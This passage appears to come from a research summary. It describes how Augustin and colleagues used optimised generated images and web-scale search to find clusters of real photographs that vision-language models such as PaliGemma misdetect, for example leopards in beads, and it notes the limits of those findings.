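The first term favors images that produce the mistake. The second uses a separate object detector to keep the object out of the image, so we don't have to retrain a generator for each excluded class. To apply the method to an image classifier, we could replace the first probability with the classifier's confidence in the class.

Augustin and colleagues then used the generated images to search a collection of billions of web images for similar real ones, kept those that the model also got wrong, and grouped them into clusters. Across 380 objects and three models, this produced 11,756 clusters with about 607,500 images. One model, PaliGemma, wrongly detected a leopard in photographs of beads, perhaps because some beads have a leopard pattern.

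They also tried a simpler version, in which a language model suggested text queries without access to the model under test. For PaliGemma, this found 1,892 clusters, while the version that optimised images against PaliGemma's answers found 3,895. This is a more demanding comparison than a search of a small test set, and it suggests that using the model's output to guide the search finds mistakes that people or language models would not think of.

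In a human check of 3,800 of PaliGemma's images, 5.2% contained the object and 7.8% were ambiguous, so the model was wrong on at least 87% of these real photographs. But Augustin and colleagues kept only images that the model had got wrong, so the clusters do not show how often it reports a leopard in a photograph of beads. Measuring that would require collecting photographs of beads without regard to the model's answers and counting how many produce the error.
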